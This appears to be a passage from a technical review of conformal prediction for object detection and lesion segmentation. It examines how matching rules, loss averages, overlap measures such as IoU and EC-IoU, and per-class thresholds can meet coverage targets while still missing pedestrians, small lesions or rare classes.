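| Generalised IoU (overlap, extended to boxes that do not touch) | 29.1 | 46.8 |
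| Hausdorff distance (smallest margin that makes the box contain the label) | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class score (one minus the probability of the labelled class) | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the last two | 1.40 | 8.7 |

On a dataset with 80 classes, matching by Hausdorff distance gives almost no margin but lists of 44 classes. This happens because the distance equals the maximum score, which is negative when the box extends beyond the label on all four sides. Suppose a pedestrian's label runs from 400 to 450 pixels horizontally and from 155 to 330 vertically. A box that fits the label exactly has a distance of 0. The box of a bus behind the pedestrian, running from 300 to 700 and from 100 to 400, has a distance of −55. The rule picks the lowest distance, so it pairs the pedestrian with the bus even though there is a perfect pedestrian box. The bus box needs no margin, but its class list has to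 grow until it includes "person".

This pairing makes coverage less meaningful for collision avoidance. The pedestrian is inside a box, so a planner that avoids all boxes also avoids the pedestrian for now. But the localisation loss would be just as low if the detector had missed the pedestrian entirely. The planner would then receive only a detection of a parked bus, with no indication that someone might step out from in front of it.

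Matching by class score has the opposite problem. It pairs each labelled person with the box that has the highest probability for "person", wherever that box is. Two people can be paired with the same box, so a missed person on the left of the image may be paired with the box around a detected person on the right. The class list is then short and correct, but the margin has to extend across the image. Generalised IoU did badly on both class lists and margins, which the researchers attribute to its weak connection with the losses that come after it.

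The enlargement of 1.06 also depends on the pixel-wise loss, which tolerates small omissions. When the boxes had to contain whole objects, the best enlargement was 1.58.

A later attempt to reproduce these experiments illustrates how little the error rate can reveal. Taylor and colleagues ran the published code with another detector, YOLOv8x. Their box counts and class lists were close to the published ones, but their margins were much smaller, with an enlargement of 1.24 instead of 4.54 in one setting. They traced the difference to a probable fault in the code that shifts boxes away from the objects when several images of different sizes are processed at once. When they ran the code that way on a smaller sample, the enlargement rose to 4.70. The evidence is indirect because the original paper does not give the number of images per batch. The fault does not affect the DETR results in the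 table.

Yet the measured localisation loss was 0.049 in the published run and 0.052 in the new one, both close to the target of 0.05. If the explanation is right, calibration compensated for the displaced boxes by enlarging them, so the fault was visible only in the size of the boxes.

Andéol and colleagues also show a result they call "technically successful", in which the method covers the aeroplane in a photograph as promised but reports the moon as a kite. The guarantee concerns only labelled objects, so a box with no labelled object inside does not count against it. They tried to add a guarantee about such false detections, but it generally failed because the share of correct boxes can go up or down as the threshold changes. A car's detector could similarly report an obstacle on an empty road.

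### Averages over objects, images and pixels

Even when every labelled object counts, the average loss may not show which ones the system misses. An object-level guarantee weights all objects equally, while an image-level guarantee weights all images equally. Suppose 90 images show one pedestrian each and ten images show a crowd of 20. If the system covers every lone pedestrian and half of each crowd, the average loss per image is 5%, because ten images have a loss of one half and the rest have none. But the system has missed 100 of the 290 pedestrians, or 34%.

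The right average depends on the purpose. An image-level average gives a lone pedestrian on a country road as much weight as a whole crowd, which may be what engineers want if each image represents one situation the vehicle must handle. It also needs a weaker assumption than an object-level average. According to Andéol and colleagues, an object-level guarantee implicitly treats objects in the same image as independent, although fog or glare may hide all of them at once.

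The loss for a single object raises a similar problem. Here are three outcomes for 20 pedestrians in 20 separate images.

| Outcome | Box-wise loss | Pixel-wise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every box leaves out 5% of its pedestrian | 100% | 5% |
| 19 fully covered, one missed entirely | 5% | 5% |
| 19 fully covered, one with 1% left out | 5% | 0.05% |

A pixel-wise limit of 5% allows the first two outcomes. If a pedestrian half a metre wide loses 5% at one side, 2.5 cm stick out of the box, which any sensible planning buffer would absorb. Missing one pedestrian in 20 could kill someone. The box-wise loss separates these two cases, but it is far higher for the harmless one, and it is the same for a missing sliver in the third row as for a missed pedestrian.

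The pixel-wise loss is still useful. In the railway study it reduced DiffusionDet's enlargement from 3.22 to 1.56, and Andéol and colleagues suggest that covering a substantial part of an object may be enough in practice. That is reasonable for objects that have a box, but to use the loss safely, engineers also need a separate limit on objects without one.

### Missed lesions in medical images

Medical imaging has the same problem in a more severe form. A segmentation model marks every pixel, or every voxel in a three-dimensional scan, that it predicts is part of a lesion. The usual loss is the share of lesion pixels the model misses. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) and *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) use this loss, as did Angelopoulos and colleagues in their test on gut polyps. Calibration lowers the probability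 threshold for marking a pixel until the average loss is within the limit.

The railway loss averaged the shares computed for each signal, so a small signal counted as much as a large one. The segmentation loss pools all lesion pixels in an image. If a scan shows one lesion of 9,500 voxels and five of 100 voxels each, a region that covers only the large lesion has a loss of 5%, although it misses five of the six lesions.

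*Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) requires the share of missed lesion voxels to stay below a chosen tolerance in, say, 90% of scans, rather than on average across scans. This stops easy scans from making up for very bad ones. It does not protect small lesions, because the scan in the example would still pass with a tolerance of 5% or more.

Recent experiments show that this happens in practice. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) describes a system that highlights the parts of a segmentation that are probably wrong, so a doctor can check them. Its loss is the share of wrong pixels it fails to highlight. Most wrong pixels lie along the outline of a lesion, where small disagreements are common and often unimportant. Missed or falsely marked parts of a lesion tend to lie further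 away, where a doctor who checks only the outline won't look.

With one threshold for the whole image, the system met its overall target but failed to highlight 31.8% of the wrong pixels away from the outline in skin images and 36.4% in breast ultrasound. Paul and colleagues then calibrated the zone near the outline and the zone away from it separately.

| | Skin images | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
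| Wrong pixels away from the outline not highlighted | 31.8% to 19.3% | 36.4% to 20.9% |
| Missed lesion regions highlighted (above a minimum size) | 72% to 82% | 61% to 76% |
| Increase in highlighted area, in percentage points | 1.6 | 4.9 |

This improvement takes little effort, but the new guarantee still applies to pixels and doesn't limit how many regions are missed. It also depended on local data. On skin images from another source, the average errors under the original thresholds exceeded both targets, and the researchers needed 100 local images to bring them back below.

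Paul and colleagues also describe a study of tumours in PET/CT scans that had the same problem as the railway detectors. A single threshold could guarantee a limit on missed tumour voxels, but not on missed lesions. Lowering the threshold enlarges regions to which the model already gives some tumour score, but cannot recover a lesion to which it gives none.

Whether a missed small lesion matters depends on what the doctor wants to know. In *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models but Does Not Certify Patient-Level Tumor Burden* (2026), all five models missed many of the same small, faint lesions, which often added little to the patient's total tumour volume. If a treatment decision depends only on that volume, a voxel loss may be adequate, but the paper recommends also reporting the number of missed lesions.

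Counting lesions is also an incomplete measure. *Spatial Atlas-Informed Loss Ensembles for Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT Metastasis Segmentation* (2026) counts a lesion as detected if a single predicted voxel touches it. According to the paper, missing a metastasis in the liver can also change a patient's treatment in ways that missing one in a small lymph node would not.

### Limits on wrong detections

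Some guarantees concern the detector's boxes instead of the labels. In their lidar study, Patel and Jung limit the false acceptance proportion. For each frame, they compute the share of detections passing an uncertainty threshold that match no annotated car, then average this share over all frames. Missed cars don't appear in the calculation, and a frame where nothing passes the threshold counts as zero.

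The average is therefore the product of two quantities:

false acceptance proportion = share of frames with an accepted detection × average share of wrong detections in those frames

The second factor is at most 1, so the proportion cannot exceed the first factor. If the system accepts a detection in only eight of 1,000 frames and all eight are wrong, the false acceptance proportion is 0.8%. This meets a 1% limit, even though the planner receives no detections of real cars.

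Patel and Jung selected thresholds under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested them under another, such as rain. Thresholds that met the 1% limit in the new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected and tested in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of at most 33%.

Those percentages exclude cars the detector had already missed. The detector combined four networks and reported a car only if at least three found it. Its detections matched 86% of all annotated cars in KITTI but only 40% in nuScenes, including distant and hidden cars. If a threshold kept 29% of the nuScenes matches, only about 12% of the annotated cars would reach the planner.

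A missed object can be more hazardous than a wrong detection, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner.

### The price of finding more objects

Engineers can set such a target directly by calibrating the confidence threshold against missed objects, as Taylor and colleagues did for YOLOv8x in bad weather. Their loss is the share of labelled objects in an image that have no box above the threshold with an IoU of at least 0.5. This loss takes location into account, which a box count does not, and counts an object without a box as a miss, unlike the box-level method.

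They allowed the detector to miss an average of 20% of objects. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs, they calibrated a separate threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand. The detector missed about 19% of the objects in each condition and produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25% of the objects in fog.

Controlling misses at night led to far more false alarms. On BDD100K, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner that treated all of these as real objects could hardly drive.

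A stricter target may be impossible to meet. Even when Taylor and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box. No threshold can therefore guarantee a miss rate of 10% in these conditions, just as no margin could satisfy the image-level target for two of the railway detectors. Some of the missed objects may have had a box that overlapped too little to count as a match, and a margin might help with those. For the rest, engineers need a better detector or another sensor.

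The number of false alarms also depends on which objects the labels include. Taylor and colleagues cite a study by Hulsman and colleagues, who calibrated a lung nodule detector to miss at most 10% of nodules on average. The detector produced 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three doctors had marked, and 118 per scan for a set of nodules with little agreement between doctors.

Because a fixed limit on misses leaves the number of false alarms open, Taylor and colleagues propose setting an exchange rate instead. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. A second model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp, so the system keeps the box if

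p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the rule keeps boxes that are at least 20% likely to be real, and with λ = 99, it keeps those at least 1% likely. This makes the trade-off visible but doesn't guarantee a miss rate. The researchers plan to add that guarantee by calibrating λ. The rule also gives every missed object the same penalty, so missing a pedestrian in the vehicle's path counts no more than missing a car parked in a side street.

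A vehicle would probably remove many false alarms by tracking boxes over time and dropping those that appear in only one or two frames. This also removes some real objects, such as a child who has just run out from behind a van. A guarantee calibrated on the detector's boxes does not count these losses. To count them, engineers would have to calibrate on the tracker's output and use whole recordings instead of single frames as the calibration units.

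## Overlap scores and the side that faces the vehicle

Engineers can use IoU to match boxes to labels and also to define a nonconformity score, 1 − IoU. This score is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for boxes that do not overlap. It gives one number per box and works equally well in an image or in three dimensions. Its weakness for collision avoidance is that it does not depend on where the vehicle is.

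### Too far and too near

Suppose a predicted box and its label, seen from above, have the same length L, the same width and the same orientation, but the prediction is off by a distance d lengthwise. The boxes share a length of L − d and together occupy L + d, so

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

The overlap score does not depend on the direction of the error. At an IoU of 0.7, which gives a score of 0.3, a car 4.5 m long may be 0.79 m nearer than its predicted box or 0.79 m farther away. If a planner stops the vehicle half a metre short of the predicted box, the vehicle hits the car in the first case and ends up 1.29 m from it in the second.

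The label can extend further beyond the predicted box if the two lengths may also differ. In the worst case, the label contains the whole predicted box and has all its extra length at one end. At an IoU of 0.7, the label is then 1/0.7 times as long as the predicted box, so it extends L(1/0.7 − 1) beyond it, where L is the predicted length.

| Object | Predicted length | Largest shift, equal lengths | Largest extension at one end |
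|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.09 m | 0.21 m |
| Car | 4.5 m | 0.79 m | 1.93 m |
| Bus | 12 m | 2.12 m | 5.14 m |

An ordinary planning buffer would absorb the pedestrian's 9 cm but not the bus's 2 m. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) also criticises IoU for underrating small objects' boxes when their absolute position error is slight. A single threshold on 1 − IoU for all classes therefore allows the least position error for the smallest objects and the most for the largest.

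The score also penalises some harmless boxes. A box that contains the whole car but is 1.5 times as long has an IoU of 0.67, lower than the 0.70 of the box that led to the collision.

### What the planner has to avoid

If calibration gives a threshold of 0.3, the prediction set contains every box whose IoU with the predicted box is at least 0.7. This set contains the label at the promised rate, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the predicted box alone, so a planner that avoids only that box can hit a car whose label was covered.

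The planner has to avoid the union of all the boxes in the set. For the 4.5 m car, the union extends 1.93 m beyond the predicted box at each end, which makes it 8.4 m long, or 1.86 times the predicted length. Schuster and colleagues derived the same factor for enlarging image boxes.

Their proof starts from the overlap. If the IoU is at least a, the label's area is at most 1/a times the area of the overlap. In the worst case all the extra area lies on one side. Enlarging a box around its centre adds the same amount on the opposite side too, so the required factor is

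1 + 2(1/a − 1) = (2 − a) / a

The factor is 3 at an IoU of 0.5. A system that enlarges every box by a factor k needs an IoU of at least 2/(1 + k), so a factor of 1.5 is enough only if the IoU never falls below 0.8.

The formula gives the smallest factor that works in every case, but most cases need far less. Schuster and colleagues tested a YOLOv5s detector on images from the CARLA driving simulator and measured how much wider each car's box had to become to cover its label. Among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7, the average factor was 1.06 and the largest was 1.59. At an IoU of at least 0.5, the largest was 2.26.

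A planning buffer hardly reduces the factor for the largest cars. Schuster and colleagues took the largest car that German law allows, 2.5 m by 7 m, and assumed the vehicle sees it along its 7.43 m diagonal. At an IoU of 0.5, a half-metre buffer lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87.

The union also covers more labels than guaranteed. For example, a labelled car half as long as its predicted box and entirely inside it has an IoU of 0.5. This counts as a miss, although a planner that avoids the union also avoids the car. Engineers who want an outer box will usually get a smaller one by calibrating its margins directly, because the margins then reflect the detector's actual errors instead of the worst errors a given IoU allows.

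*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) gives a different kind of IoU guarantee. For each object, the method returns several candidate pixel-by-pixel outlines, and at a chosen rate, at least one of them exceeds a given IoU with the true outline. A test on vehicles targeted 90% coverage at an IoU above 0.842. This is useful to a person who can look at the candidates and pick one, but a planner cannot tell which candidate meets the IoU threshold, and even that one may leave out almost 16% of the vehicle.

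### Distance errors along the vehicle's path

In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo and Google (2021) showed that IoU can reveal little about collisions. They proposed the support distance error (SDE), which compares two distances with their true values.

- The lateral distance runs from the nearest point of the object to a line through the centre of the ego vehicle, drawn in the direction it is heading.
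- The longitudinal distance runs from the nearest point of the object to a second line through the centre, at right angles to the first.

For each distance, the error is the true value minus the one computed from the predicted shape. A positive error means the prediction sticks out towards the vehicle's line, and a negative error means it leaves part of the object uncovered. SDE is the larger of the two errors in absolute value.

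The researchers compared SDE with IoU on the validation data of the Waymo Open Dataset, using the lidar detector PV-RCNN. They enlarged the ego vehicle's box by 80% and counted a collision whenever an object's lidar points, collected over all the frames that showed it, overlapped the enlarged box. They then checked whether the detector's boxes gave the same result.

| | Collision correctly flagged | Collision wrongly flagged or missed |
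|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.903 | 0.904 |
| Median IoU | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Mean SDE | 0.114 m | 0.162 m |
| Median SDE | 0.094 m | 0.153 m |

Mean IoU was practically the same whether the detector was right or wrong about the collision, while mean SDE was 42% higher when it was wrong. These "collisions" are close approaches in recorded traffic, not crashes. The comparison favoured SDE, which used the same lidar points as the collision test, while IoU compared the predictions with labelled boxes. It is still striking that mean IoU barely differed, and the boxes involved would pass almost any benchmark.

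Deng and colleagues also calculated SDE for later positions of the ego vehicle, up to ten seconds ahead. They moved each predicted shape along the object's true path so that errors in predicting motion did not affect the result. Collision checks became less accurate and mean SDE rose at longer horizons. IoU stayed the same because it does not depend on the vehicle's position.

Part of the distance error comes from representing cars as boxes, because real cars do not fill the corners. Within 5 m of the vehicle, the mean SDE was 10.7 cm for the detector's boxes and 5.9 cm even for the labelled boxes. A network that replaced each predicted box with a closer-fitting polygon reduced the detector's error to 6.3 cm.

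A safety score should keep the sign of the error. Without it, the car that is 0.79 m nearer than predicted and the one that is 0.79 m farther away have the same SDE, just as they have the same IoU.

### Coverage of the label

Another repair is to change what the overlap is divided by. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) is

IoGT = area of the overlap / area of the labelled box

Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) reaches 1 once the predicted box contains the label, and enlarging the box further does not change the score. Bansal, Singh and colleagues chose it in *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) because a single box around two neighbouring road users is good enough for avoiding both, although its IoU with either may be below 0.5. The pixel-wise loss that Andéol and colleagues bounded for railway signals is, in effect, one minus IoGT. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction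 and Conformal mAP* (2025) calibrates margins so that the box contains the whole runway, and so has an IoGT of 1, at a chosen rate.

Bansal and colleagues also sorted the labelled objects by risk and measured recall, the share of objects found, separately for each group. An object counts as found if the predicted boxes cover at least 80% of it. The time horizon is the time the ego vehicle needs to stop,

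time to stop = (speed + 7.5 × delay) / 7.5 + delay

where 7.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum acceleration or braking and the delay is the computing time, 0.1 seconds. At 15 m/s this gives 2.2 seconds.

An object poses an imminent risk when it would hit the vehicle within that time if both kept their speed and direction. It poses a potential risk when some combination of acceleration, braking and steering could make them collide. To test this, the researchers draw a circle around the position each would reach at constant velocity, with a radius of ½ × 7.5 × t² after t seconds. They check whether the circles come close enough for the vehicle and the object to touch. All other objects form the third group.

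In 24 driving sequences from the Waymo dataset, 952 of 27,973 labelled objects posed a potential risk and none posed an imminent one. A guarantee of 90% coverage over all these objects would allow about 2,797 misses, so a system could miss all 952 potentially risky objects and still meet its target. Because no object posed an imminent risk, these recordings cannot be used to measure how well a detector finds objects just before a crash.

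Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can score well on their measure and still report so many phantom obstacles that the vehicle cannot drive. They call such a vehicle "still safe", which is true only if the vehicle doesn't brake hard in moving traffic. IoGT does not penalize oversized boxes, so it needs a second measure alongside it.

### Adding distance to coverage

A box can cover an object in the camera image and still be at the wrong distance, so *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combines IoGT with a distance check. Its Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) set two conditions for a three-dimensional box.

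1. In the camera image, the predicted box must contain the labelled one.
2. Seen from above, the nearest point of the prediction must be no farther from the vehicle than the nearest point of the label, and the visible sides of the two boxes must not cross. Without the rule about sides, a rotated box could be near enough at one point and still leave a corner of the object exposed.

The graded version multiplies IoGT in the image by an average distance ratio:

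USC = IoGT × (r_c × r_l × r_r)^(1/3)

The three ratios r are for the closest point and the outermost left and right corners visible from the vehicle. Each is the labelled distance divided by the predicted distance, or 1 if the predicted point is nearer than the labelled one. The formula for this ratio in a 2026 paper by the same group can never fall below 1, which contradicts that paper's own description.

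Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, took another approach and kept the penalty for oversized boxes. Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) gives each point of the label a weight,

weight = (distance to the label's centre / distance to the point)^m

where both distances start at the ego vehicle and a larger m puts more emphasis on the near side. Writing W for a weighted area, A for an ordinary one, P for the prediction and G for the label,

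EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G))

It equals 1 only for a perfect fit. For distant objects all the weights approach 1, and the measure becomes ordinary IoU.

The table applies these measures to the 4.5 m car, which is 1.8 m wide. Its rear is 10 m straight ahead of the camera, and its roof is level with the camera at a height of 1.5 m.

| Measure | Box 0.79 m too far away | Box 0.79 m too near |
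|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SDE, sign dropped | 0.79 m | 0.79 m |
| IoGT, seen from above | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| IoGT, in the camera image | 0.86 | 1 |
| USC | 0.80 | 1 |
| EC-IoU, m = 4 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

IoGT distinguishes a box that is too near the vehicle from one that is too far only in the image, where a nearer box looks larger. Seen from above, its score doesn't depend on the direction of the error, and neither does IoU's. USC gives the box that is too near a full score, while EC-IoU gives it a lower score for the error but still scores it above the box that is too far.

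The difference between IoU and EC-IoU is clearest for large vehicles. Liao and colleagues computed EC-IoU for four detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset. For cars it was within 0.04 of IoU, but for trucks it was 0.08 to 0.18 lower. One lidar detector, SSN, had an IoU of 0.74 for both classes, but an EC-IoU of 0.73 for cars and 0.61 for trucks. They suggest that trucks' size makes them hard to cover from the vehicle's angle.

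Matching rules can also take the vehicle's position into account. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* rejects a match if the predicted box's nearest surface is farther away than the labelled box's by more than a set tolerance. *Contour Errors* (2025) decides matches by comparing the parts of the outlines that face the vehicle. This makes sense in a benchmark because a rejected match counts against the detector. But in box-level conformal calibration it would be counterproductive, because it would discard the pairs with the most dangerous distance errors.

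### Evidence from simulated driving

A measure that favours near boxes is useful only if it predicts collisions better than the usual measures. Liao and colleagues tested USC in simulated valet parking, where a pedestrian crosses the driveway and the vehicle brakes fully if it detects an object within braking range. They ran twelve camera-based detectors 100 times each and correlated the detectors' benchmark results with their collision rates.

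| Benchmark measure | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP, mean average precision over all classes | 0.699 |
| NDS, the nuScenes score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes | 0.806 |
| mAUSC, the mean USC of matched boxes over all classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC, the average of NDS and mAUSC | 0.925 |

mAUSC alone did hardly better than NDS. Liao and colleagues explain that the detector missed the pedestrian entirely in some runs, and USC measures only boxes that have a match. Combining mAUSC with NDS accounts for the missed objects.

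The evidence for the combined score is promising but limited. Ten of the twelve detectors were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and all twelve were tested on the same kind of crossing. Even if the twelve data points were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.806 for NDS would be roughly 0.43 to 0.94.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites these correlations and extends the comparison to nine detectors on nuScenes, using cameras, lidar or both. Camera detectors came much closer to the lidar ones under mAUSC than under IoU, because many of their errors were oversized boxes or underestimated distances. PGD, a camera detector, and BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, were strong on the standard measures but weaker on mAUSC. The earlier study had similarly found that, within 10 m, PGD had higher mAP and NDS than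 FCOS3D, another camera detector, but lower mAUSC.

The 2026 study also tested detectors that add data from roadside sensors at an intersection. With lidar alone, the roadside data raised average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% when matching used IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when it used EC-IoU. The gain was smaller under EC-IoU because the combined system found more objects but tended to place their boxes slightly too far from the ego vehicle. With cameras and lidar together, most of the gain remained under EC-IoU, where average precision rose from 60.9% to 68.4%.

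Liao and colleagues also added EC-IoU as a training loss for SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving system in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path. The table shows averages over ten training runs on nuScenes.

| Training loss for detection | Collision rate | NDS | IoU | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.111% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| With EC-IoU, m = 2 | 0.086% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
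| With EC-IoU, m = 4 | 0.078% | 51.5% | 43.5% | 43.3% |

The collision rate fell by nearly 30%, even though NDS and IoU became slightly worse. A developer who chose between these systems by standard detection accuracy would have picked the one with the most collisions. The test used recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the planned path, so the size of the reduction may differ on the road.

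### From a measure to a conformal score

USC and EC-IoU measure a detector's average performance on test data, and training with EC-IoU changes the detector without limiting how often its boxes are wrong, so none of these results is a conformal guarantee. Engineers can calibrate the detector after training, or build USC or EC-IoU into the nonconformity score.

The simplest change is to use 1 − IoGT instead of 1 − IoU. IoGT is never lower than IoU, so the calibrated threshold can only stay the same or become stricter. At any threshold, the farthest a label can extend beyond the predicted box is the same for both measures. The region the planner must avoid therefore never extends further at either end, and it may shrink because small labels inside large boxes no longer count as errors.

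Conformal risk control is more demanding because its loss must never rise as the set grows. For a box with an adjustable margin, 1 − IoGT meets this condition. The loss 1 − IoU violates it by falling until the box fits and then rising again, and EC-IoU has the same problem.

Even the graded version of USC can fail this condition. For example, suppose a bus 12 m long and 2.5 m wide is crossing 10 m ahead, and the predicted box fits it perfectly, so USC is 1. Enlarging the box by 20% brings its long side nearer but moves the two visible corners outwards, from 11.7 m to 12.1 m away. The distance ratio falls and USC drops to 0.97, even though the larger box contains the smaller one. The larger box still meets both yes-or-no conditions here, so a score could instead be the smallest enlargement at which a box meets them.

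A signed distance error is even simpler. It works like the one-sided score in the example of the car ahead, but measures distance to the object's nearest surface. If the calibrated threshold is 0.4 m, the planner treats every object as 0.4 m nearer. Covering a cyclist whose box is too narrow also requires a lateral score.

These distances depend on the path along which engineers measure them. Deng and colleagues used the path the vehicle actually drove, which nobody knows in advance on the road. If the planner chooses its path after seeing the prediction set, it may favour gaps that exist only because a box is misplaced, and the calibration errors would no longer be representative. Engineers therefore have to fix the path, or a rule for choosing it that does not use the prediction set, before they calibrate.

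## Class labels and classes that are not on the list

A planner needs an object's class as well as its location. It can pass a pole at full speed but has to allow for a pedestrian stepping into the road. Conformal prediction can produce a set of possible classes for each object, just as it produces a margin around each box.

### How average coverage can hide a rare class

The usual class score is one minus the labelled class's probability, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the detector gives an upright shape at the kerb a probability of 0.50 for "pole", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.15 for "traffic sign", the prediction set is {pole, pedestrian}.

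A single threshold for all classes can give even more uneven results than in the earlier example of cars and cyclists. In a hypothetical test, 95% of the objects are vehicles, 5% are pedestrians and α = 0.1.

| | Objects | Labelled class in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 950 | 890 | 93.7% |
| Pedestrians | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The prediction sets meet the 90% target but miss four pedestrians in five. Even at α = 0.05, they could miss every pedestrian. Nearly all the scores that determine the threshold come from vehicles, so this can easily happen when a detector was trained on few pedestrians and gives them low probabilities.

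*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes overall coverage as an average of the class coverages, weighted by how common each class is. It also uses an unweighted average, called macro-coverage. In this example, macro-coverage is only 57%, which reveals the problem.

### A threshold for each class

Class-conditional calibration computes a separate threshold for each class from that class's examples. With 50 labelled pedestrians and α = 0.1, the pedestrian threshold is the 46th smallest of their scores. If that score is 0.92, every set in which "pedestrian" has a probability of at least 0.08 includes it. On average over calibration sets, at least 90% of pedestrians then have "pedestrian" in their set, but so do many poles and signs that look a little like pedestrians.

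This method needs many examples of every class. With 50 examples, one system's coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with about one point with 1,000 examples. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 per class, but their driving datasets had fewer for the rarer classes. At α = 0.01, a class with fewer than 99 examples gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that noisy thresholds for rare classes often make the sets too large.

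Ding and colleagues propose using a weighted average of the shared threshold and the class's own. With equal weights, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.92 average to 0.81, so "pedestrian" would need a probability of at least 0.19. The guarantee is weaker, because overall coverage is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − 2α, or 80% here, and no single class has a guarantee of its own. In their experiments, overall coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

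*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the classifier's internal weights to estimate thresholds for classes that have no calibration examples. A class whose weights resemble those of many other classes is easy to confuse with them, so it usually needs a looser threshold. In a test on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, all calibration examples of 300 classes were removed. The method raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points with sets of the same average size, while none of eight other methods produced a clear improvement. The guarantee still holds only on average over all objects.

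Octadion and colleagues also could not measure any improvement in worst-class coverage with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even when they chose the thresholds using the test labels. A team with a dozen labelled examples of wheelchair users therefore can't calibrate a useful threshold for that class and could hardly tell whether one taken from elsewhere works.

### From class sets to box margins

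Class uncertainty also affects the box, because different classes can need different margins. The two-step method of Timans and colleagues therefore uses the widest margin that any class in the set requires. If cars need 20 pixels and buses need 45, an object with the set {car, bus} gets a margin of 45 pixels.

Timans and colleagues calculate that 99% coverage for the class and 90% for the box give a joint coverage of at least 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, assuming the two steps fail independently. Ries and colleagues object that distance, occlusion and poor images make both steps harder at once. They show that the figure still holds if the two kinds of success are not negatively correlated. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because the two miss rates add up to at most 11%, so joint coverage is at least 89% without any assumption about how the failures are related.

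The size of the class sets matters more. In tests by Timans and colleagues, the sets contained up to about four classes on average. Ries and colleagues averaged 1.8 classes per set on KITTI with a score designed to keep sets small, and 3.5 with a similar score that lacked this feature. Their classifier was more than 99% accurate on that dataset. A vehicle most needs protection against a wrong class when the classifier is less certain, but Ries and colleagues did not run the two-step method on their other two driving datasets, where they expected less certain classes to produce larger sets and overly wide boxes.

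A prediction set can also be empty if no class is probable enough. An empty set gives no class margin, so Ries and colleagues always keep at least the most probable class.

### When some confusions cost more

The class score depends only on the probability of the labelled class, whatever the detector mistook the object for.

| Labelled class | Its probability | Most probable class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
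| Truck | 0.20 | Car (0.75) | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | Pole (0.75) | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.7, a truck classified as a car and a pedestrian classified as a pole each count as one miss. A planner that treats a truck as a car may misjudge its braking distance or blind spots but still plans for a vehicle, whereas one that treats a pedestrian as a pole plans for an object that won't move.

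The simplest remedy is to choose a different miscoverage level for each class, as Timans and colleagues' method allows. Engineers could accept missing 10% of trucks and 1% of pedestrians, provided they have at least 99 labelled pedestrians. Ding and colleagues instead keep a single threshold, but divide each class's probability by the class's frequency and multiply the result by a weight the user chooses. With equal weights and the 95:5 mix above, an object with a probability of 0.90 for "vehicle" and 0.10 for "pedestrian" gets 0.95 for "vehicle" and 2 for "pedestrian", so "pedestrian" enters the set first. This favours rare or important classes but guarantees coverage only on average.

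Both remedies treat a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist like a pedestrian mistaken for a pole. To separate these cases, engineers need a penalty for each pair of classes. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses such penalties to choose among sets of three diagnostic classes:

cost = penalty for set size + smallest penalty between the recorded class and any class in the set

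The size penalty is 0 for one class, 0.5 for two and 1 for three. On the road, the pair "pedestrian, pole" might have a penalty of 10 and the pair "pedestrian, cyclist" a penalty of 1. For a pedestrian, the set {cyclist} would then have a much lower penalty than {pole}. The study computes each set's expected penalty under 21 scenarios for the class probabilities and compares the sets by their highest expected penalty. Because these expected penalties depend on the model's own probabilities, choosing the set with the lowest maximum does not in itself guarantee anything.

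Conformal risk control could provide a guarantee for the second part of the loss, because adding a class to the set never raises the smallest pairwise penalty, as the method requires. The size penalty violates this condition, so engineers would have to leave it out. They would also need a separate limit for pedestrians, because missing every pedestrian would add only 0.05 to the average loss if each miss had a loss of 1 and pedestrians made up 5% of the objects.

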